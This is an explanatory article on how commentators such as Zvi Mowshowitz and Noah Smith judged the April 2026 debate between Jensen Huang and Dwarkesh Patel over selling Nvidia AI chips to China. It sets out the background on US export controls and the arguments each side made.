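# How commentators judged the Jensen Huang and Dwarkesh Patel debate on selling AI chips to China

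## What did Huang and Patel argue about?

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, with China as the main target. Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, wants to sell more of its chips in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for this in a 15 April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The two disagreed for close to 40 minutes. Other writers soon published verdicts on who had argued better, and most were unfavourable to Huang.

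Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it ever since. The company began with graphics processors for video games. The Hoover Institution (2026), introducing a podcast about him, credited Huang with turning that technology to AI and building the most valuable company in the world. He has an obvious interest in the question because the controls keep Nvidia's chips out of China. Patel is known for his interviews, many of them with people in AI. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, described him as an interviewer who tries to help guests explain their worldviews and rarely debates them, though he did debate Huang.

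### The interview

The recording runs more than an hour and a half. *Jensen Huang*, the transcript Patel published with it, marks the China discussion from 57:36 to 1:35:06. Pirate Wires (2026), an online magazine, called the conversation cordial until the China discussion began.

The first 57 minutes are about Nvidia's business, and some of what Huang said there bears on China. Patel asked what protects Nvidia from competitors. He noted that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, had trained two of the three leading models, and that about 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five very large cloud companies with the engineers to write their own low-level software. Huang answered that most of the computing those companies buy goes to outside customers, who choose Nvidia because so much software already runs on it. He also said that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years,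 because a manufacturer that can build one can build many.

Patel then turned to China. He said that he did not know what he thought about selling chips there, and that he liked "to play devil's advocate against my guests". When he interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, he had argued the other side, asking why America and China could not both have very powerful AI. His questions to Huang therefore may not match his own view. Smith nevertheless wrote that Patel thinks selling more chips is "not a great idea".

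### The technical terms

Both men assumed that listeners knew how AI chips work. Most of their factual disputes were about *compute*, or computing power for AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, either per second (how fast a chip or data centre is) or in total (how much work went into a model). Patel used the industry's shorthand, "flops". Counting chips is a poor measure of compute because one new chip can do the work of several older ones.

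AI companies use compute in two ways. *Training* builds a model by using an enormous amount of data to adjust its internal numbers. *Inference* runs the finished model, whether to answer one question or to operate a million copies at once. A country with more compute can train a given model sooner and run more copies of it afterwards, and Patel used both points in his argument.

A chip's computing power depends partly on its *process node*, the label for a generation of chipmaking. The labels look like lengths (7nm, 3nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same space and less electricity used per operation. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, put the Nvidia H200 at the 5-4nm node and its coming successor, Vera Rubin, at 3nm in *Export Controls*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Patel described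 Chinese manufacturers as stuck at 7nm.

He attributed this to China's lack of *extreme ultraviolet lithography* (EUV) machines. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and they use EUV for the most advanced circuits because its very short wavelength can draw finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, which need repeated passes to draw comparable features.

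Memory is another limit. A processor is idle until its data arrives, so AI chips carry *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor. Bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between memory and processor each second. Huang said China has plenty of HBM2, an older generation. Patel suggested that the newest generation might have almost ten times the bandwidth, though he said he did not have the numbers to hand.

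*CUDA* is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Nvidia has spent two decades on it, and Huang called the developers and programs built around it the company's "great treasure". A programmer who writes for CUDA can expect the program to run on several hundred million Nvidia processors already in use. Switching to another company's chip takes work, and a customer who finds it too much work stays with Nvidia, which economists call *lock-in*. Huang's case for selling to China rests heavily on lock-in. He calls the layers AI depends on an American *technology stack*, or a "five-layer cake". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly lost his composure’*, a news account of the exchange, lists them as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications.

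### Two kinds of export control

Huang and Patel argued about chip controls, which stop China from buying finished chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation above the H200. "Export controls on chips" can also mean equipment controls, which stop China from buying the machines that make advanced chips, such as ASML's EUV systems. Smith separated the two policies before he began scoring, and found very little dispute in Washington about equipment controls.

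The two policies interact because equipment controls limit what China can make for itself, and the less it can make, the more it gains from buying Nvidia's chips. High-bandwidth memory falls somewhere between them because it is a finished chip that Chinese companies such as Huawei want as a component for their own AI chips.

Both policies took their present form on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department announced what CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls the most expansive export control action in decades. The table draws on the chronology in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, and adds the January 2026 rule.

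| Date | Finished chips | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls cover Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. | Controls cover equipment for certain advanced-computing uses. |
| October–November 2023 | New thresholds catch the A800 and H800. Nvidia announces the H20, L20 and L2 for China. | Commerce revises the equipment specifications. |
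| December 2024 | China-wide controls cover high-bandwidth memory. | Controls extend to tools that serve both old and new process nodes, and to techniques that stretch deep ultraviolet machines further. |
| May–August 2025 | Commerce restricts the H20, then approves it on terms that give the US government 15% of proceeds. | Commerce requires licences for chip-design software in May and drops the requirement in July. |
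| January 2026 | Commerce opens case-by-case licensing for chips up to about the H200. | The January rule makes no change. |

For three years, Nvidia responded to each threshold by designing a chip just under it, and Commerce then moved the threshold. The January 2026 change instead allowed China to buy a chip that Nvidia had built for its ordinary customers and that was much more powerful than any it had designed for China.

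### The rules in April 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, put this into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then the Bureau had reviewed licence applications for these sales under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant refusal. It now reviews them case by case, so a licence is possible but not guaranteed.

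To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000. The Bureau gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Chips that exceed either limit, including Blackwell, still face the presumption of denial.

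The rule also caps volume. The processing performance that a company exports to China in a given product may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product since launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send China up to half a million. The exporter must certify besides that:

- sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers;
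- the buyer is not a military or military-intelligence user, and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test every shipment there, by sample, before it leaves.

The 25% charge that press summaries often present as part of the Commerce rule comes from a separate presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It is a tariff on imports into the United States, but it reaches exports to China because of Commerce's licensing terms. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Commerce will license only shipments that start from the United States after testing there. Each chip bound for China must therefore enter the United States first, and it incurs the tariff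 on entry. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so the tariff falls on the chips bound for China.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) raises doubts about whether this arrangement is lawful. Congress has banned fees "in connection with" export licence applications, and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. No court had ruled on the arrangement when the Service published the paper in March 2026.

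Few chips reached China under the new rule at first. On 24 February, a Commerce official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Chinese restrictions were part of the reason. According to Howell's commentary for CSIS, Chinese customs officials said in January that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and the government told domestic firms to halt their orders. It later let a handful of firms import some, while steering buyers towards Chinese alternatives.

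None of this detail came up in the interview. Patel mentioned the H200 once, to compare it with a Huawei chip. Huang never specified which chips he wanted to sell, only that the United States should get the best ones first, so listeners could reasonably understand his proposal differently.

### Why Patel began with Mythos

Patel opened with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic had announced eight days earlier, on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers ("zero-days"), nearly all of them without human steering. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security,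 for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to a group of large companies and organisations, including Nvidia, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. By October 2026 it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its vetting.

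Mythos gave Patel a concrete example of what had been an abstract worry. An American company had reached a dangerous capability first and was using its lead to give defenders time to prepare. If a Chinese developer had got there first, defenders might not have had that time. Anthropic made a similar point in the announcement, writing that such capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

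### The course of the argument

Patel asked whether China would threaten American companies and national security if it had the chips to train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", and that China has plenty of the same kind and amount. He added that China makes at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips, employs half of the world's AI researchers and has plenty of energy. To address the danger, he wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for. He also warned against a split in which open-source AI runs only on foreign hardware and American hardware runs only closed models.

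Patel cited estimates that China produces about a tenth as many flops as the United States. He accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but argued that American labs would get there earlier and that, even afterwards, a thousand automated hackers would be less dangerous than a million.

**Combining older chips.** Huang said this reasoning works only if China has no compute at all. AI work can be split among many processors, so China could "just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm", using four or ten times as many. That would take more electricity, but he said energy in China is practically free and fully powered data centres were standing empty. He argued that efficiency matters in America because power is scarce there. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions". When Patel raised the problem of slow memory, Huang answered that Huawei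 is a networking company and can link its chips together.

**DeepSeek on Huawei.** Huang then argued that most progress in AI has come from better algorithms, which makes China's researchers its main advantage. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models openly, released a model first on Huawei's hardware. Models tuned for Chinese chips, he argued, would spread the use of those chips around the world. Patel objected that models can be moved between chips, as Anthropic runs its own on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. Huang said that moving a model to a different chip takes a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East and the global south would choose whatever ran best without extra work.

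Patel asked how America would benefit if China reached the next Mythos first using Nvidia hardware. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." Patel then questioned the assumption that Huawei would replace every chip Nvidia did not sell, since by his figures Huawei's Ascend 910C has between a third and a half of the H200's performance. Huang answered that the Chinese use twice as many. Patel accepted that China might eventually out-manufacture everybody, but said he was concerned about the next few years. Huang replied that, in that case, it was most important in those years for the world's models to be on American technology. He asked why the chip industry should lose a whole market to benefit "that one company".

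Patel quoted Amodei, who had likened chip sales to boasting that Boeing had made the casings for North Korea's nuclear missiles. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then compared chips to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses and which the United States does not export freely. Huang called that "a lousy analogy", later explaining that the Chinese can make chips themselves.

**The "loser" reply.** Patel said that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years and Chinese rivals had risen anyway, so he asked why Nvidia's chips would lock anyone in. Huang took this as a prediction that Nvidia would lose. He replied, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser," which became the most widely shared line from the debate. He argued that drivers can change car brands overnight, but computing platforms such as x86 and ARM, the two main processor designs,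 keep their users because so much software depends on them.

Huang and Patel disagreed about how to weigh additional compute for China against additional sales for American industry. Huang accused Patel of arguing as if any compute for China meant losing everything, and called such extremes "childish". Patel said that he had no threshold in mind and that any additional compute helps to train a better model. Huang asked him to acknowledge in return that any additional sale benefits American industry. Patel would not agree if the chips ran models capable of cyberattacks, because they would then enable "a weapon of a kind". Huang said that the same logic could justify restricting ordinary processors, memory or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States already controls the technology for making the most advanced memory.

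Patel said that Huang seemed to be contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better and that China would do exactly the same things without Nvidia. Huang saw no conflict: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." Patel replied that better chips provide more compute, which produces a better model. Huang first said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, then granted the point about compute and asked, "So what?" He argued that America would gain from having developers on its technology, and he compared the alternative to telecommunications equipment, where he thought bad policy had driven American companies out of the world market.

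Patel asked Huang to set aside the benefits of selling chips to China and say whether there was a potential downside. Huang instead described the downside of export controls, saying that China's chip industry would gain scale and build its own ecosystem, which Chinese open models would then spread abroad.

Huang closed by predicting that in a few years the United States will want to export its AI technology to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. He wants to repeat the conversation with Patel then, and expects to tell him that restricting chip sales to China made America concede the world's second-largest market "for no good reason at all". He added that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China, and that America should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first of each generation.

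Patel also objected that, for the prediction to come true, Chinese 7nm chips would have to compete abroad with Nvidia's 1.6nm chips. Huang replied that node labels explain little about performance. He said that from Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, to Blackwell, transistors improved by about 75% while overall performance rose 50-fold, with the difference coming from architecture, networking and software. He also said that China would not stay at 7nm. Patel then moved on to Nvidia's chip designs.

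## How did Zvi Mowshowitz and Noah Smith score it?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the whole interview point by point the day after it, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Noah Smith scored only the China discussion, on 29 April, two weeks after the interview. Both judged that Huang had argued badly. Smith called Mowshowitz's analysis very good and referred readers to it for the parts he left out, so he had read it before publishing his own. Their agreement therefore counts for less than agreement between two independent readings would.

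### Mowshowitz's method and disclosures

Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that includes a weekly review of AI news. His post on the interview has two levels of bullet points. The upper level gives what Huang or Patel said, mostly in paraphrase, and the lower level gives Mowshowitz's comments, so it is easy to see which remark he is answering. But he leaves out some points, and some of his paraphrases of Huang are mocking, so anyone who wants to judge Huang's wording also needs the transcript. He ends with other people's reactions and a discussion of whether his verdict depends on expecting superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work.

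He discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, which may make his verdict more credible because he argues against sales that the company wants. But he also argues that Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes. If he is right, keeping those chips out of China may barely reduce its profits or the value of his shares.

### Bounded distrust

Mowshowitz began by warning that Huang was promoting his own company's interests and that listeners should apply "bounded distrust". The phrase comes from *Bounded Distrust* (2022), in which the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people can still learn a good deal from a biased source if they know which lies it will avoid. In his example, a liberal who distrusts Fox News sees it report, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. Alexander thinks the viewer should believe the report, because Fox slants its coverage but does not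 invent mass shootings, and inventing one would cause a scandal far worse than the usual complaints about bias.

Alexander's other main example is a Washington Post article that suggested Abraham Lincoln was a friend of Karl Marx. Most of its statements were literally true, but they led readers to a false conclusion. Lincoln had read a newspaper that published Marx, for instance, which is no evidence that he read Marx.

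Mowshowitz's reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, appeared the same year. He accepted the idea but thought institutions had become more willing to break the old rules. He would still believe the stadium report because Fox was making a clear factual claim with specific details, and people would soon find out if it were false. Getting caught would hurt Fox more than the story would help it. Fox also had nothing to gain from inventing this particular story and did not usually tell this kind of lie. He added that a source with enough at stake might sacrifice all its credibility for a single lie. He also treated a missing statement as evidence, because a source that only hints at something may not be able to get away with asserting it.

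In April 2026 Mowshowitz counted Huang among the speakers who follow such rules, in contrast to Elon Musk, whose numbers and timelines Mowshowitz considers absurd. He wrote that Huang makes self-serving arguments that are nonsense, but avoids "provably false factual claims or absurd predictions". He thought Huang had mostly followed the rules in the interview, though a few claims came close to breaking them.

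Several of his comments follow from this rule:

- Mowshowitz accepts that Huang's figures for China's share of mainstream chips and AI researchers are probably true. He rejects the conclusion he thinks Huang wanted listeners to draw, that China has all the chips and talent it needs.
- Huang praised Nvidia's relationship with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Mowshowitz gives this no weight, because Huang would have said the same if the relationship were bad.
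- Huang said that customers place an order and wait their turn, and that Musk never begged him for chips. Mowshowitz disbelieves this. Nobody had asked about Musk, the denial was oddly specific, and for years Nvidia had charged less than the market would pay, which gave buyers every reason to plead.
- Huang admitted that he had failed to invest early in Anthropic because he did not understand how much compute it would need. Mowshowitz accepts this, and it is an embarrassing thing for the head of Nvidia to invent.

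Bounded distrust is useful for claims that a listener cannot check. It is less useful for arguments, because their soundness doesn't depend on who makes them. Mowshowitz answers Huang's arguments on their merits, but he often also tries to explain why Huang makes them, and his explanations vary. In one place he says Huang genuinely fails to grasp how powerful AI may become. In another he says Huang understands why it matters little whose chips run a Chinese model, and is pretending not to. Mowshowitz also begins by judging that Huang avoids provable falsehoods, but later calls Huang's case that China has too much chipmaking capacity "simply flat out false".

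Mowshowitz's opinion of Huang later became much worse. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after revelations of extramarital affairs, one of them with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Five days later, in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused Huang and Nvidia of acting in bad faith for years and treating the US government as an adversary so that they could sell China their best chips. He acknowledged that some officials disputed that the woman was a spy. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that Huang was chief executive again by 4 December. The accusations affect how far to trust Huang's word, but not whether his arguments in the interview are sound.

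### Mowshowitz's split verdict

Mowshowitz splits the interview at the start of the China discussion. He finds Huang mostly fair before that point, with the usual praise a chief executive gives his own company. He agrees that Nvidia was right to concentrate on chips and leave the cloud business to others. He accepts that its advance purchases of scarce components, about $100 billion so far, give it a big edge for some years. He also believes Huang's explanation that designing new chips for old process nodes would take too much engineering effort. Apart from the story about orders, he mainly doubts Huang's claims about CUDA. He thinks Huang exaggerated its value to the largest customers, since Google and Anthropic run their models on other chips.

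On China his judgement is much harsher. He complains that Huang wanted "many things both ways":

- Nvidia's chips are far better than China's, but China can manage with its own.
- America is so far ahead that a few sales do not matter, but refusing those sales gives up the world's second-largest market.
- Selling to China would not change how much compute it has, but would decide whether its developers stay on CUDA.

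Some of these are easier to reconcile than Mowshowitz allows. Huang's claims about compute and CUDA are consistent if Huawei can replace every chip Nvidia doesn't sell, because China would then have the same compute either way, and Nvidia's sales would affect only which platform it uses. Whether Huawei can is a factual question, and Mowshowitz thinks it plainly cannot.

He also concludes that Huang cares about nothing except selling Nvidia's chips. His main evidence is an exchange in which Huang said it is good news when an AI model runs best on American hardware and bad news when the world's models run best on someone else's. Mowshowitz infers that Huang would count it as a win if China built the best model, so long as it ran best on Nvidia. But Huang told Patel that a Chinese lead of that kind would not be good. The exchange does show how much weight Huang gives to hardware compared with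 everything else AI depends on.

Mowshowitz thought Patel did a great job in a difficult interview, and suspected that Patel mostly believed the side he had presented as devil's advocacy. His one criticism was tactical, that Patel talked mostly about training dangerous models and could have said more about the other reasons a country wants compute, such as running AI throughout its economy.

Mowshowitz thinks Huang's arguments were wrong and, separately, that they failed to persuade. He has less evidence for the second claim, because the reactions he collected come largely from people who already write about AI or policy and are little evidence of how an ordinary listener took the interview.

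### What he granted Huang

Mowshowitz strongly supports one of Huang's proposals, that American and Chinese researchers should talk about AI safety. He would welcome agreements on what not to do with AI, such as putting it in command of nuclear weapons. But he thinks the proposal is an especially poor answer to the danger from models like Mythos. He says China has a long record of carrying out cyberattacks after agreeing not to, and that Huang offered no way to verify an agreement. Even if the Chinese government kept its word, it could not control everyone else, because Chinese developers release their models openly and North Korea could use them too. He thinks it is much easier to agree that nobody will build a dangerous capability than to agree that nobody will use it.

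He also agrees with Huang that America would suffer if people became too frightened of AI to use it or to train as software engineers, but he sees no link between this and export controls. He adds that most Americans who dislike AI are worried about jobs, deepfakes and the environment, and that warnings of catastrophe contribute little to their dislike. Huang's example was radiology, which some people had predicted AI would eliminate but which now has a shortage of workers. Mowshowitz, who covered the hour and a half of conversation in a day, partly attributes the shortage to many doctors having avoided the field. A reader objected in the comments that the number entering it had risen throughout 2020–2025.

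On trade, he accepts that an extra sale by an American company is good for America if nothing else is known about it, but he denies that this settles a case where much more is known. He suggests a compromise in which Nvidia could discuss selling its surplus to China once it had met all Western demand, and says Huang opposes that too. The compromise is stricter than the January rule's ban on delaying American orders, because it would allow no sales to China while the shortage lasts.

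Some critics he quotes saw only greed in Huang's case. He thought such reactions "about one notch too harsh", though he agreed that Huang's arguments were weak.

### Smith's score

Smith organised his post by argument and put his finding in each heading. The first is that Huang's claim that China already has enough compute "is not coherent". Smith tests the claim by asking what else would have to be true if it were right. For example, if AI companies could do equally well by wiring together cheap older chips, they would have no reason to pay Nvidia's prices. He says that he is not an AI researcher and cannot evaluate the engineering, but this test does not require him to. It can show that two of Huang's statements conflict, but not which one is wrong.

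Noah Smith judges that Huang "didn't do very well" overall. He says Huang contradicted himself and ignored or dismissed some of Patel's most important points. He also credits Huang with some interesting arguments and important points that he did not articulate especially well. Smith praises Patel for pressing Huang on specifics while giving him room to talk.

Smith is more reserved about Patel's case than about his performance. He restates the case as saying that a lead in AI gives the United States a military edge, which helps balance China's superiority in manufacturing weapons such as drones. He calls this coherent but not "a slam-dunk", because it relies on many assumptions. He does not list them there, but among those in his summary are that a model's hacking ability will matter in a real conflict and that China's models will stay behind if it cannot buy the chips.

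Smith's post is for paying subscribers, and the free opening ends just under the second heading, in which Smith faults Huang for ignoring the success of the equipment controls. The free part includes his overall verdict but only one argument scored in full, and it does not identify which of Huang's points he found interesting. Near the start, Smith says that nobody would be debating the chip controls if the equipment controls had not succeeded so well.

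### Smith's earlier case for the controls

He explained why he wants the controls in *America's chip export controls are working*, published on 2 January 2026, after Trump had agreed to H200 sales. That was more than three months before the interview, so the article gives his general views and doesn't assess anything Huang said to Patel.

Smith's argument is mainly about deterring a war. China can now manufacture far more than the United States, so he thinks America's main chance of winning would be to use better technology in a short, limited war. If China's leaders stop fearing that kind of defeat, they become more likely to attack Taiwan. Smith does not expect America's technological lead to last indefinitely. He wants to delay a war by five or ten years, because by then Xi Jinping might have lost power, China's ageing population might be less willing to fight, or India might be a stronger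 counterweight. By this reasoning, selling H200s to China makes a world war "a bit more likely".

Smith admitted that he did not know how armed forces would use large language models, but suggested drone swarms or large-scale hacking. By April, Mythos had given him a concrete example of such hacking, but this was still far from evidence that China's leaders would be deterred.

In the same post he rejected the idea that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. He thought the controls might even leave Chinese chipmakers with products that suit only their home market. He also argued that Beijing would not keep demanding an end to the controls if they were helping China build its own industry. Later that month, Beijing turned away the H200s that Washington had agreed to sell. The refusal fits Smith's belief that China puts self-sufficiency first, but it weakens the argument based on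 Beijing's demands.

Smith had taken a side in print before he scored the debate. In the subtitle of his April post, he states as fact that export controls are holding back Chinese AI.

### Where the two assessments differ

Mowshowitz and Smith agree that Huang contradicted himself on compute, that Patel pressed him well, and that the United States benefits from staying ahead. They differ most over Huang himself. Smith calls him "one of the premier industrialists of our time" and, in the free part of his post, criticises Huang's arguments without drawing conclusions about his motives, whereas Mowshowitz considers Huang's motive the biggest finding.

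Mowshowitz and Smith also leave out different things. Smith begins by separating chip controls from equipment controls, which Mowshowitz does not do. Mowshowitz also discusses Nvidia's chips in general, although Washington had by then agreed to license the H200 and was still refusing to license Blackwell. His commentary leaves out Taiwan, which is central to Smith's January case. A reader defended Huang's side in the comments by arguing that China has less reason to attack Taiwan and risk destroying the factories if it can buy excellent chips made there. Smith's argument about deterrence supports the opposite policy, and his January post does not consider the reader's argument. The free part of his April post does not mention Huang's proposal for talks with China.

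Mowshowitz also draws a conclusion about the policy itself. He says that if good arguments against export controls exist, he has not heard them, and he takes Huang's to be the strongest that Huang can make. One executive's performance in a live argument is weak evidence about what a better-prepared opponent could say. Mowshowitz tries to allow for this by setting out a stronger case for selling, which he credits to the investor David Sacks, and he rejects that as well.

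Smith warned his readers that Mowshowitz is "very focused on the concept of superintelligence". Mowshowitz expects superintelligence, probably soon, but says his verdict doesn't depend on it. He argues that while chips are scarce, every chip sold to China is one that America does not get, and that compute already matters to the economy and national security. Smith's post gives him some support, because Smith finds the same incoherence about compute by looking at little more than Nvidia's prices.

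The expectation has more effect on how certain Mowshowitz is. He considers Huang's case completely unconvincing for anyone who thinks human-level or superhuman AI is plausible within about ten years, and says that others should be "more receptive" to it but still reject it. He also attributes both the missed investment in Anthropic and much of Huang's argument about China to Huang's failure to take that prospect seriously. A reader who does not share the expectation can set that explanation aside and still accept the complaints about contradictions. That reader would be close to Smith's position, which is that Huang argued badly and that the case against him is coherent but depends on assumptions that neither man in the interview had proved.

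## What did other commentators conclude, and who sided with Huang?

Most other commentators also thought Huang had argued badly. Few defended his arguments outright, but several admired how he handled himself. One of the best-known supporters of his policy did not say who won the debate.

Some of the assessments are full articles. Jordan Schneider, who writes about China and technology, published *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* in ChinaTalk. *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, by the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), looks at what the interview meant for Nvidia's business. *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips* is a short, angry post by the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026). Two more came from investment writers: MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* and Howard Lindzon's *Do As Much As Needed, As Little As Possible*. *Adults and children* (2026) is a post on a small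 personal blog.

Others reacted in short social media posts, which Mowshowitz collected within a day. These commentators include Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike; Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank; Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy; Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode; and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The pseudonymous commentator teortaxes wrote a longer defence of Huang, which Schneider quoted.

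| Commentator | Date (2026) | Judgement of the argument | Stated view of the chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk (Schneider) | Undated | Patel wins "on substance and speaker points" | Supports them and wants Congress to stop Trump loosening them too far |
| Kantrowitz | 17 April | Huang's answers "fell flat" | None |
| Miessler | 16 April | Huang "would not listen" | Sides with Amodei and Patel |
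| Pirate Wires | 17 April | Names no winner in its free opening | None in its free opening |
| Alperovitch | 15–16 April | Huang admitted that he only wants to sell more chips | None outright, but hostile to Huang's campaign against them |
| Stapp | 15–16 April | Huang gave a "misleading answer" about China's chip production | None outright, but thinks more compute would change China's cyber capabilities |
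| Wildeford | 15–16 April | Huang was "frustrating and wrong" | Supports them |
| Ball | 15–16 April | Huang "mostly fails" | None, but dislikes the pressure to support them |
| Calvin | 15–16 April | "Completely unpersuaded" by Huang | None |
| MBI Deep Dives | Undated | Huang's arguments "weren't convincing enough" | Leaned slightly towards selling before listening |
| Lindzon | Undated | Both men held their ground | Leans towards Patel |
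| *Adults and children* | 26 April | Huang was the adult in the room and has good points | Unsure |
| teortaxes | Undated | Huang argues less well than his critics, but his judgement is no worse | None |

### Huang's defenders

Mowshowitz called a defence by Ed Elson, co-host of the podcast *Prof G Markets*, the most serious he had seen. He objected that Elson's metaphors, when thought through, support the opposite conclusion. But he did not quote the defence or say what the metaphors were, so his readers cannot judge Elson's case from his account.

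The defence by teortaxes is much easier to assess, because Schneider ended his critical article with a long extract from it. Teortaxes concedes that Huang is worse than his critics at building consistent, lawyerly arguments, a skill teortaxes calls "coffee salon intelligence". But Huang rose from cleaning toilets as a young immigrant to a position of enormous power over AI, and teortaxes thinks someone with that record can have good judgment and still explain it awkwardly. In teortaxes's view, Huang is so determined not to lose that he avoids self-defeating moves. Listeners should therefore try above all to learn which moves he considers self-defeating, even when he cannot defend that judgment in conversation.

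Huang has spent three decades judging which products customers will adopt and stay with, so his forecasts about Huawei and CUDA deserve some weight. But he was making those judgements for Nvidia, and his success in business does little to show that he can judge whether selling to China is also good for American security.

*Adults and children* is undecided on the chips themselves ("honestly not sure who's right"), though the writer enjoyed hearing Huang "beat Dwarkesh down" when Patel's arguments seemed simplistic. The writer thinks Patel, like nearly everyone, has accepted the logic of a new cold war. The writer gives some weight to Huang's warning that the controls push Huawei to build an alternative that could come to dominate AI in the global south, and agrees more firmly with his call for American and Chinese researchers to talk, because such contacts have become much rarer over the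 past 10–15 years.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is a clearer ally of Huang's on policy. He agreed with Trump's decision to let China buy the H200 and described it as a return to longstanding American policy. He wrote that before Patel interviewed Huang, so he was not judging the debate.

Two of the people Trump picked in December 2024 to advise him on AI, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, also appear in Mowshowitz's post. Sacks has argued, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that if Nvidia's hardware dominates in China, American models and applications will too. Krishnan did not say who had won, but he thought people's reactions followed directly from whether they expected the leading labs to build superhuman AI within a few years.

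The investor Gavin Baker backed Huang on one technical point, that it is difficult to move a model to a different chip. In a post that MBI Deep Dives quoted at length, he argued that this is getting harder because developers increasingly design each model around the way a particular system connects its processors. Baker was writing about how American AI companies choose their chips and did not discuss sales to China.

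### Argument and performance

Schneider judged that Patel won the debate and also gave him the higher speaker points, which judges in American school debating award separately for delivery. Schneider had built a website that lays out the two men's arguments, with one mode in the style of a school debate and another as a rap battle. He thought Huang stretched the truth most when talking about how many chips China's factories can make.

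Many other commentators focused on Huang's temper. Kantrowitz wrote that Huang, normally a "master of media", lost his calm. Mowshowitz repeatedly described him as on "tilt", a poker term for playing badly out of frustration, and thought he had resorted to name-calling by the time he called the comparison with nuclear weapons "lunacy". But when Patel offered to change the subject, Huang said he was enjoying the argument. Mowshowitz believed him, reasoning that someone in Huang's position rarely gets to have a real one. Schneider admired Huang for agreeing to the interview and for turning down Patel's offer to change the subject.

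Kantrowitz compared the interview to a Rorschach test. Some listeners thought Huang had bravely made his case to a needlessly hostile interviewer, while others thought he had lost his composure over ordinary, informed questions. Both groups were judging how the two men behaved, which doesn't depend on whether China already has enough compute. Kantrowitz suggests that the truth is somewhere in the middle. The middle position he describes is that Nvidia is dominant but not invincible, which does not settle who argued better.

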